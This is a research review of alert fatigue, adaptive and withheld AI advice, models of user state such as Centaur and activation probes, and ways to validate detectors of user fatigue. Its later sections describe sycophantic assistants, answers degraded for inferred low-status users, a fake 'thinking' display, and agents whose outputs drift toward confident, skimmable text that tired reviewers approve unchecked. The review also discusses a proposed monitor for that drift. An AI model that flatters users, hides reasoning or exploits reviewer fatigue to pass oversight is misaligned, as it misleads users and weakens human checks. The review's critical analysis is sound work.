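Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share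 of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

If those figures describe cause and effect, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance falls to 14%, and she acts on only 0.56. The typical clinician saw 3.2 per visit. However, the analysis compares different clinicians, and those who saw more reminders may have differed in other ways. Dismissing a reminder is also often the right decision.

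Alert fatigue could come from overload, when people get more alerts than they can sort through, or from desensitisation, when an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. Ancker and colleagues found signs of overload but not of desensitisation, since acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

### A model of engagement

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, modelled how a system could avoid wearing out its user. They cite Ancker and colleagues for the idea that needless warnings desensitise people, although that study's evidence points to overload rather than desensitisation. In their model, the user has a hidden level of engagement $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance that she follows the advice she gets. The advice is always correct, so she is right when she follows it, and otherwise she does as well as she would have alone.

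Engagement then changes at a rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\begin{cases}(1-\eta)\,\theta_t & \text{if she got advice and would have been right alone}\\ \theta_t & \text{if she got no advice and was right}\\ \theta_t+\eta\,(1-\theta_t) & \text{if she was wrong, or would have been without the advice.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a radiologist starts fully engaged and the rate is 0.3. She reads two familiar scans, which she always gets right, and then an unfamiliar one that she would get wrong alone.

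| Scan | Engagement afterwards, with advice on every scan | Engagement afterwards, with advice on the unfamiliar scan only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 × 0.7 = 0.70 | 1 |
| Familiar | 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.64 | 1 |

A radiologist who has had advice on every scan has only a 49% chance of following the advice on the unfamiliar one. Two needless suggestions have created a 51% chance of an error that she would otherwise have avoided. Her engagement then rises whether or not she follows the advice because, under the model's assumptions, she learns as much from making an avoidable error as from advice that prevents one.

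Steyvers and Mayer's system can observe whether each case is familiar and, afterwards, whether the answer was correct, but not how engaged the person is. It keeps a probability for each level of engagement, as the trust estimators do, and simulates possible futures to decide whether advice now would lead to more correct decisions overall. In an illustrative run of 100 cases, with familiar and unfamiliar cases alternating in blocks of 20, the simulated person was right 91% of the time with planned advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Averaged over many runs, the gap between planned and constant advice was smaller. The first row of the next table gives these averages for a person who, without advice, gets every familiar case and 30% of unfamiliar cases right. Each of the other rows changes one setting.

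| Setting | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes more slowly (rate 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Alone, she gets every unfamiliar case wrong | 92.8% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| Alone, she gets 70% of unfamiliar cases right | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Alone, she gets 90% of familiar cases right | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
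| Alone, she gets 80% of familiar cases right | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

Planning helps most when engagement is slow to recover. It doesn't help once the person gets a fifth of the familiar cases wrong, because the best plan is then to advise on every case. Oddly, the third row implies that with planned advice, a person who always fails on unfamiliar cases ends up more accurate than one who gets some of them right, because she needs all the advice she gets and so stays engaged.

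These results depend on strong assumptions. Steyvers and Mayer assume that the advice is never wrong, so over-reliance cannot occur and more engagement is always better. If real advice were that good, the obvious step would be to let the machine decide. They also assume that people can tell what they would have answered without the advice, which is hard for anyone who saw the advice first. Finally, they assume that correct but redundant advice always lowers engagement, whereas in the hospital robot model each success maintained or raised trust. They did not test the model on people.

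### Early experiments with adaptive advice

Researchers had already tried adapting advice to an estimate of the user. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely a person was to be right on each case. Participants first predicted, without help, whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers derived a few decision rules from each participant's answers, and the participant could correct the rules. To estimate how likely the participant was to be right on a new case, the system checked how well the rules did on similar cases with known answers. In a preliminary study with 30 people, the estimates correlated at 0.48 with actual accuracy.

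The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups and used an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 20 more cases.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer, and both parties' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| AI's answer first if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise only after their own | 76.7% |
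| AI's explanation, with its answer only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The gains over the group that saw only the AI's confidence were about one case in 20, and only the gain from changing the order was statistically significant at the usual threshold. As expected, people who couldn't see the AI's answer did worse than those who could on cases where the person seemed likelier to be right but the AI was correct.

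Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an algorithm to choose when and how to help people make decisions. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The researchers collected data from 142 people who received four kinds of help in random combinations: none, an explanation without an answer, an answer with an explanation, or an answer on request. From these data, the algorithm learned one policy to maximise accuracy and another to maximise people's learning. The researchers measured learning with later questions that people answered alone.

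The researchers tested the policies on 316 people and then on 964. In both experiments, people made more correct decisions with the accuracy policy than with an answer and explanation on every case. Some groups also beat the AI. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition") were right 75% of the time, against 71% for the AI. Much of this gain came from withholding wrong advice, which the policy could do because the researchers had included whether the AI was right in its inputs. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real system would have only an uncertain estimate of its own accuracy.

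Learning was harder to improve. The learning policy beat the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. It never did clearly better than constant advice. In the second experiment, explanations without answers taught these people more than answers with explanations did, but also led them to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about loss of skill over months.

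### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

A simpler approach is to test for over-reliance directly. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving people logic puzzles under time pressure and including some probe questions where the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong. Two probes were enough to predict with more than 90% accuracy whether someone would be among the more over-reliant half. Adapting the help to the result made the over-reliant people more accurate and made no difference to the others. In a hospital, the probes would have to use old cases, so that a wrong suggestion could not affect a patient's care.

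*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) adapted a simulated AI's advice to users' trust in it. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each group. After each of 30 cases, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

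In the adaptive groups, the AI added reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason report that accuracy rose by 10% to 19% in low-trust cases and by 8% to 20% in high-trust cases. These figures cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so the effect on all decisions is smaller. Giving reasons in every case helped less and sometimes did harm. With a real language model and 60 laypeople, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8% when trust was very low or very high.

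The system needed people to report their trust, because estimates inferred from their behaviour correlated with their ratings at no more than about 0.5. In real work, the right answer is also rarely known after every case.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the engagement model. In the experiment, 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions, giving a first answer before seeing an AI's advice. One group got advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions.

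| Self-rated financial skill | Accepted later advice after constant advice | Accepted later advice after selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the less confident could be due to chance, but the difference in how the two groups responded probably isn't. Among confident people whose first answer was wrong, acceptance under constant advice fell from 56.7% early to 41.4% later, while under selective advice it held steady. This resembles the fall in engagement that Steyvers and Mayer assume, but only for people who think they know the subject. People's actual accuracy did not predict the effect, so a system that adapted only to skill would miss the people whose engagement falls under constant advice.

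Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the mental burden of weighing each recommendation. Confident people reported about a fifth less burden with selective advice, but in the statistical analysis this accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference in their acceptance. Selective advice also seemed to make confident people's final answers more accurate, though this analysis was exploratory. The experiment lasted 15 minutes and did not measure learning.

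Two economic studies suggest other reasons to hold back advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Hoong, a Harvard researcher, reports a randomised experiment in which loan specialists made better decisions with a coarse version of an AI's risk score than with the exact score or with no AI.

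### The case against withholding correct advice

A doctor could reasonably object to a system that withholds a correct answer so that she will pay more attention next week, because it puts today's patient at risk to benefit a later one. In Steyvers and Mayer's default setting this risk doesn't arise, because the person never errs on familiar cases. But when she gets 90% of them right, the planned policy still withholds advice on half of all cases, presumably the familiar ones. If so, she gets about five of every 100 patients wrong without any warning. A hospital would struggle to explain this to those five patients, but it might accept the policy because total errors fall from 19.4 to 17.5.

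A second objection is that such a system manipulates its user. It privately estimates her state and chooses what she sees to change how she behaves. Steyvers and Mayer say one aim is to avoid actions that lead people to disengage from the AI or switch it off. Their system is rewarded only for correct decisions, so engagement matters only as a way to prevent errors. But a company that made money from usage could reward engagement itself, and users could hardly tell the difference.

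However, *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) argues that withholding AI help can be a deliberate way to prevent over-reliance and strengthen people's agency. Giving constant advice is also a choice about what people see, and it may weaken their attention and perhaps their skill. The objections to withholding advice therefore apply most strongly when the withholding is hidden and the user cannot override it.

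Disclosure answers part of the charge of manipulation. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system models their trust, and reject misrepresenting what the AI believes. One of their own interventions falls short of this standard. When trust was low, the screen showed a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not improve decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues call a clear explanation a baseline requirement, since users may otherwise mistake missing advice for a failure. They told participants that the AI would advise when its input was judged to be beneficial, but chose the silent cases at random. Their results therefore show how people respond to being given a reason for silence, but not how they respond when that reason is true.

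An accurate disclosure also has to explain what the system's silence means. If a radiologist believes that the system stays silent only when she is likely to be right, she may treat silence as reassurance and check less carefully. She could then make an omission error, as readers did in the Nottingham experiment when the AI failed to mark a cancer. If the system is silent to preserve her attention, its silence is much weaker evidence about the scan.

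A system can also let users reveal withheld advice themselves, for instance by pressing a button. This mostly answers the objection that the system is hiding something, but it does not help everyone equally. When Buçinca and colleagues offered advice on request, people with a high need for cognition opened it 52% of the time, and those with a low need for cognition 21%. A hospital that relied on the button would leave many of its less inquisitive staff without advice.

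A system should show urgent warnings even when the user is tired of alerts, but this works only if such warnings are rare. Ancker and colleagues studied drug alerts about dangerous interactions and allergies, and found that clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. Nearly a third of the alerts were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Removing repeats is the least troubling way to reduce advice, because the clinician has already had the information. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, also mentions softening alerts or turning off those with little clinical value.

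Where time allows, the system can wait for the person's answer and give advice only when it disagrees. It then never has to withhold a correction to avoid giving redundant advice, and silence means that the machine reached the same answer. However, the person has to commit to an answer on every case, which takes longer, and an imperfect machine will still raise some false alarms. In an emergency, such as when a driver is about to hit something, a warning that waits for the person's answer would come too late, so the system has to warn first, even though some warnings will be unnecessary.

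## Language models as estimators of the user's state

A system that adapts its advice to a person needs an estimate of that person's state, and language models can supply one in two ways. Researchers can train a language model on records of human behaviour and use it to predict what people will do. A chat assistant can also estimate its user's state from the conversation alone, even if nobody designed it to.

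### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

Most models of human behaviour cover a single kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many with one model, Centaur. They gathered over ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and rewrote each person's session as text. In some of the experiments, people repeatedly chose between slot machines with unknown odds. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to give a high probability to the choices people had made. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

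They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made at step $i$, its score over $N$ choices is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i,$$

and lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and specialised psychological models 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on some tasks outside its training data. On a game with three slot machines, it scored 0.42, while a specialised model fitted to a similar game with two machines scored 0.98.

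Binz and colleagues report no test of fatigue or of advice from a machine, but two of their analyses are closely related. In one, they used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict nearly four million response times, since people tend to take longer when they are less sure. Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for that of the specialised models. Both figures include variation that the statistical analysis estimated separately, probably including differences in speed between people, so Centaur's own contribution is smaller. A response that was slow because the person was tired would count as unexplained variation.

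The other analysis concerns how people weigh experts. Participants chose between two products, each with good or bad ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple rule missed, and used them to find a short formula that fitted as well as Centaur. The formula combines counting the good ratings with following the most reliable expert. A reviewer who sees warnings from several automated tools might use the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

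Each record in the data covers a whole session in order, so it could show whether people's choices become more erratic towards the end. The data include little information about the participants, a gap that Binz and colleagues acknowledge.

### Human choices without human limits

To predict how a tired or overloaded reviewer will behave, a model needs to reproduce human limits as well as human preferences. Critics doubt that Centaur does. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported critics' findings that it could recall an excessive number of digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a 2025 critique, adds that it behaves implausibly when researchers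 make simple changes to an experiment.

A model can be useful without working as the mind does, as long as its behaviour is realistic. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur's behaviour is realistic by letting it make a series of choices on its own, instead of predicting a person's next choice from the previous ones. In one game, the first slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People switch machines some rounds after such a change. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the better machine, and in some runs it stayed with the same machine to the end.

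In another slot machine game, Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing on its own, won about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. But Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect the game was designed to measure: people explore more when they have more rounds left. Players can win similar amounts on average with different strategies. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the right one, so its limits differ from people's.

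Part of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also did so when told always to press the same key, although following that instruction would have led to very different predictions. Given only the sequence of keys people had pressed, it still beat them on two. It did best with the full text, so it does use information about the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise attribute much of its advantage to the sequence of past choices.

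The same shortcut would appear accurate on workplace records. Claude Code users approve almost all of its prompts, so a model that always predicted approval would almost always be right. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

Smaller models may suit workplaces better. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method by Rmus and colleagues in which an ordinary language model writes short psychological models as program code. These models matched or beat Centaur without fine-tuning. An employer could read such a model, add a term for hours worked and check whether that improved the predictions.

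### The picture of the user inside an assistant

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers. If $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ a list of weights learned from labelled examples, the probe's estimate that the user belongs to a given category, such as college graduates, is

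$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}.$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for the user's age, gender, education and social status on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. The training data were conversations that language models wrote while playing users of each kind. On other such conversations, the probes were right at least 94% of the time.

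The researchers then asked 19 people to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. But all 19 people had at least a college degree and 17 were aged between 18 and 34, and labelling every participant a college-educated adult woman would have been right at least 82% of the time. Over all turns, the probes were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

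Changing the activations changed the answers, so the chatbot's model of the user affects its behaviour. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. One participant noticed that answers became much shorter after a change to the education or status setting.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) later examined what such probes detect. They point out that users in the synthetic conversations reveal themselves mostly through stereotypes. They built 14,000 conversations that separated what users stated about themselves from the topics they discussed. All three models they tested inferred users' traits, especially gender and race, from stereotyped topics. For some groups, the topics overrode what users had said at the start, so a man who talked about designing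 clothes could end up represented as a woman. Using the probe to push the activations back towards the stated identity largely corrected this.

Models infer much less from real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, could describe the users in 7,481 conversations. Kimi K2.6 got their education level right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three levels. Always giving the most common level would have scored 60%. The model did better on English proficiency, at 70% against 59% for the most common answer. Probes on two smaller models also performed poorly, though above chance in most cases. The high accuracy on synthetic conversations is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant can infer about an ordinary user.

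### Guessing expertise from a question

Education is at best a rough guide to what someone knows about a particular question. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested whether GPT-4o could judge someone's expertise from a single question. They gave it each question five times and asked it to choose one of five levels, from novice to expert, or "unknown". Agreement among its five answers was 41 on a set of exam questions and 31 on a set of school science questions, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. It answered "unknown" to the school questions 83% of the time. No real user had asked these questions, so "unknown" was arguably the right answer.

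Cao and Huang's remedy is for the assistant to question the user first. With 1.2 extra questions on average, their system identified expertise almost three times as accurately. But the users in this test were language models with part of the necessary knowledge hidden. Real people may be vague, get annoyed or claim to know more than they do. Still, a question that tests the user's knowledge gives better evidence than vocabulary, which anybody can copy from a web page.

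How people type may also reveal their expertise. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 40 students as they asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and the researchers used a language model to predict the ratings. More expert students typed technical terms faster and more evenly.

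| Method | Average error, in points on the 5-point scale |
|---|---|
| Earlier method that predicts one level for a whole session | 1.31 |
| Best earlier method | 1.16 |
| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| Keystrokes only | 0.79 |
| Text only | 0.49 |
| Text and keystrokes | 0.40 |

Just over half of the students' ratings were 1, which explains the result of the constant guess in the "novice" row. Both earlier methods did worse than this guess, so the reported 66% reduction in error is relative to a weak baseline. The last three methods also used ten of the same student's questions with their ratings, and may mostly have learned which subjects the student felt sure about. The ratings record the students' confidence, not their skill. A tired expert would presumably also type more slowly, so a system that relied on keystrokes could mistake fatigue for ignorance.

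Students were more satisfied when the chatbot matched its detail and terminology to their expertise, rating its answers 4.36 out of 5 rather than 3.71. The chatbot used the level that students reported and did not infer it. The result supports asking people what they know and adapting to the answer, but it doesn't show that students understood more. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) mentions more useful evidence from an earlier system, which matched its jargon to the user's and improved task success.

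There appear to be no tests of whether an assistant can detect confusion or tiredness from conversation alone. Researchers tend to detect overload with sensors. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 people in which bodily and behavioural signals determined when a language model offered help, which improved accuracy and workload. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) describes plans to use eye-tracking and EEG so that an assistant can give overloaded users shorter summaries and suggest breaks. There is also no good evidence on whether assistants add or drop warnings for users who seem tired or inexperienced.

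### Worse answers and easy agreement

A language model may give worse answers when it has information about its user, whether stated or inferred. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues cite an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024), in which language models gave fewer factual answers when the text before the question described a user with less education or weaker English.

The effect seems much smaller when a model's only information about the user is the conversation. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups of users, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342. On the other questions, at most two answers in 50 differed. But individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000, and their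 topic, such as travel or a job search, predicted the answers better than the user's background. The models had to answer with a number or a yes or no, so the experiment could not detect shorter explanations or missing warnings.

An assistant can also please users by agreeing with them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agreeable models endorsed users' views and actions more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such agreement discourages people from checking, and that people mistake a polished style for reliability. If a tired programmer asks an assistant to confirm that a change looks fine, a quick yes saves the programmer effort and may earn a high rating even if the change is faulty. Satisfaction scores alone therefore cannot show whether adapting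 to a user has helped.

### Checking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires

Mitchell and colleagues describe how this problem could grow over time. A tired person may approve an agent's plan because it reads well, when an alert person might have questioned it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. People are then less likely to check carefully, which makes their next approvals even less informative.

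To detect it, they propose style-fatigue covariance analysis, in which a developer or employer would track whether an agent's output becomes more confident, easier to skim or denser as its user shows more signs of fatigue. The proposal is new, and they report no data on it.

A change in the mix of tasks could easily produce a false alarm. Suppose an agent always writes 300 words about a large code change and 100 about a small one. If a reviewer handles eight large changes and two small ones in the morning, then two large and eight small ones in the afternoon, the average summary falls from 260 words to 140 even though the agent's style has not changed. The analysis should therefore compare only similar tasks.

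A developer also needs a measure of fatigue that does not come from the conversation. If short messages from the user count as a sign of tiredness, and the agent tends to match the length of the user's messages, measured fatigue will correlate with the length of the agent's replies even when the user is wide awake. Hours on shift would be a safer measure. The developer could then test for a causal effect by giving the agent the same task after a conversation recorded early in a shift and after one recorded late, and comparing the summaries.

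A change in style may even help a tired reader, who might take in more from a short summary. Planted errors could settle this by showing whether reviewers catch fewer of them with the late-shift style. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that any measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. If developers trained agents to keep summary length and tone constant, the change might show up in features nobody was measuring.

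### What text can reveal

| State | What a conversation may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the topic | Choice of terms, answers to a test question | Whether the user understands the terms or copied them |
| Confusion | Repeated questions, a wrong restatement of the answer | Misunderstandings the user has not noticed |
| Fatigue | A direct statement, more typing errors than usual | Whether haste or a small keyboard caused the errors |
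| Attention | Questions about details of the output | Whether a user who simply approves has read it |
| Reliance | Accepting or disputing a suggestion | Whether the user had good reason to accept |

Knowledge is the most promising of these states to estimate, because an assistant can ask a question whose answer it can check, much as in knowledge tracing. Attention is the least promising, because careful and careless approvals look the same.

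Fatigue is also hard to detect because most users at any moment are probably not very tired. Suppose 10 in every 100 users are very tired, and a detector flags 70% of them but also 20% of the others. It will flag 7 users who are very tired and 18 who are not. An assistant that shortened its explanations for everyone flagged would mostly shorten them for users who are not very tired.

A validation study would have to measure each state independently of the conversation. A short test without AI help could measure knowledge. Planted errors, together with records of sleep and hours worked, could measure fatigue. The study should follow real workers over whole shifts and test the detector on people whose data was not used to build it. It should also compare the detector with a baseline that always gives the same answer, which would have exposed the weak methods in the keystroke study. The researchers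 would then switch the adaptation on and off at random, count the errors people caught, and ask them whether they were satisfied.

Studies should report results separately for people working in a second language, since an awkward sentence could be misread as a sign of ignorance or tiredness. Studies also need enough of these participants to estimate the error rate precisely. If a detector misjudged 10 out of 40, its true error rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%.
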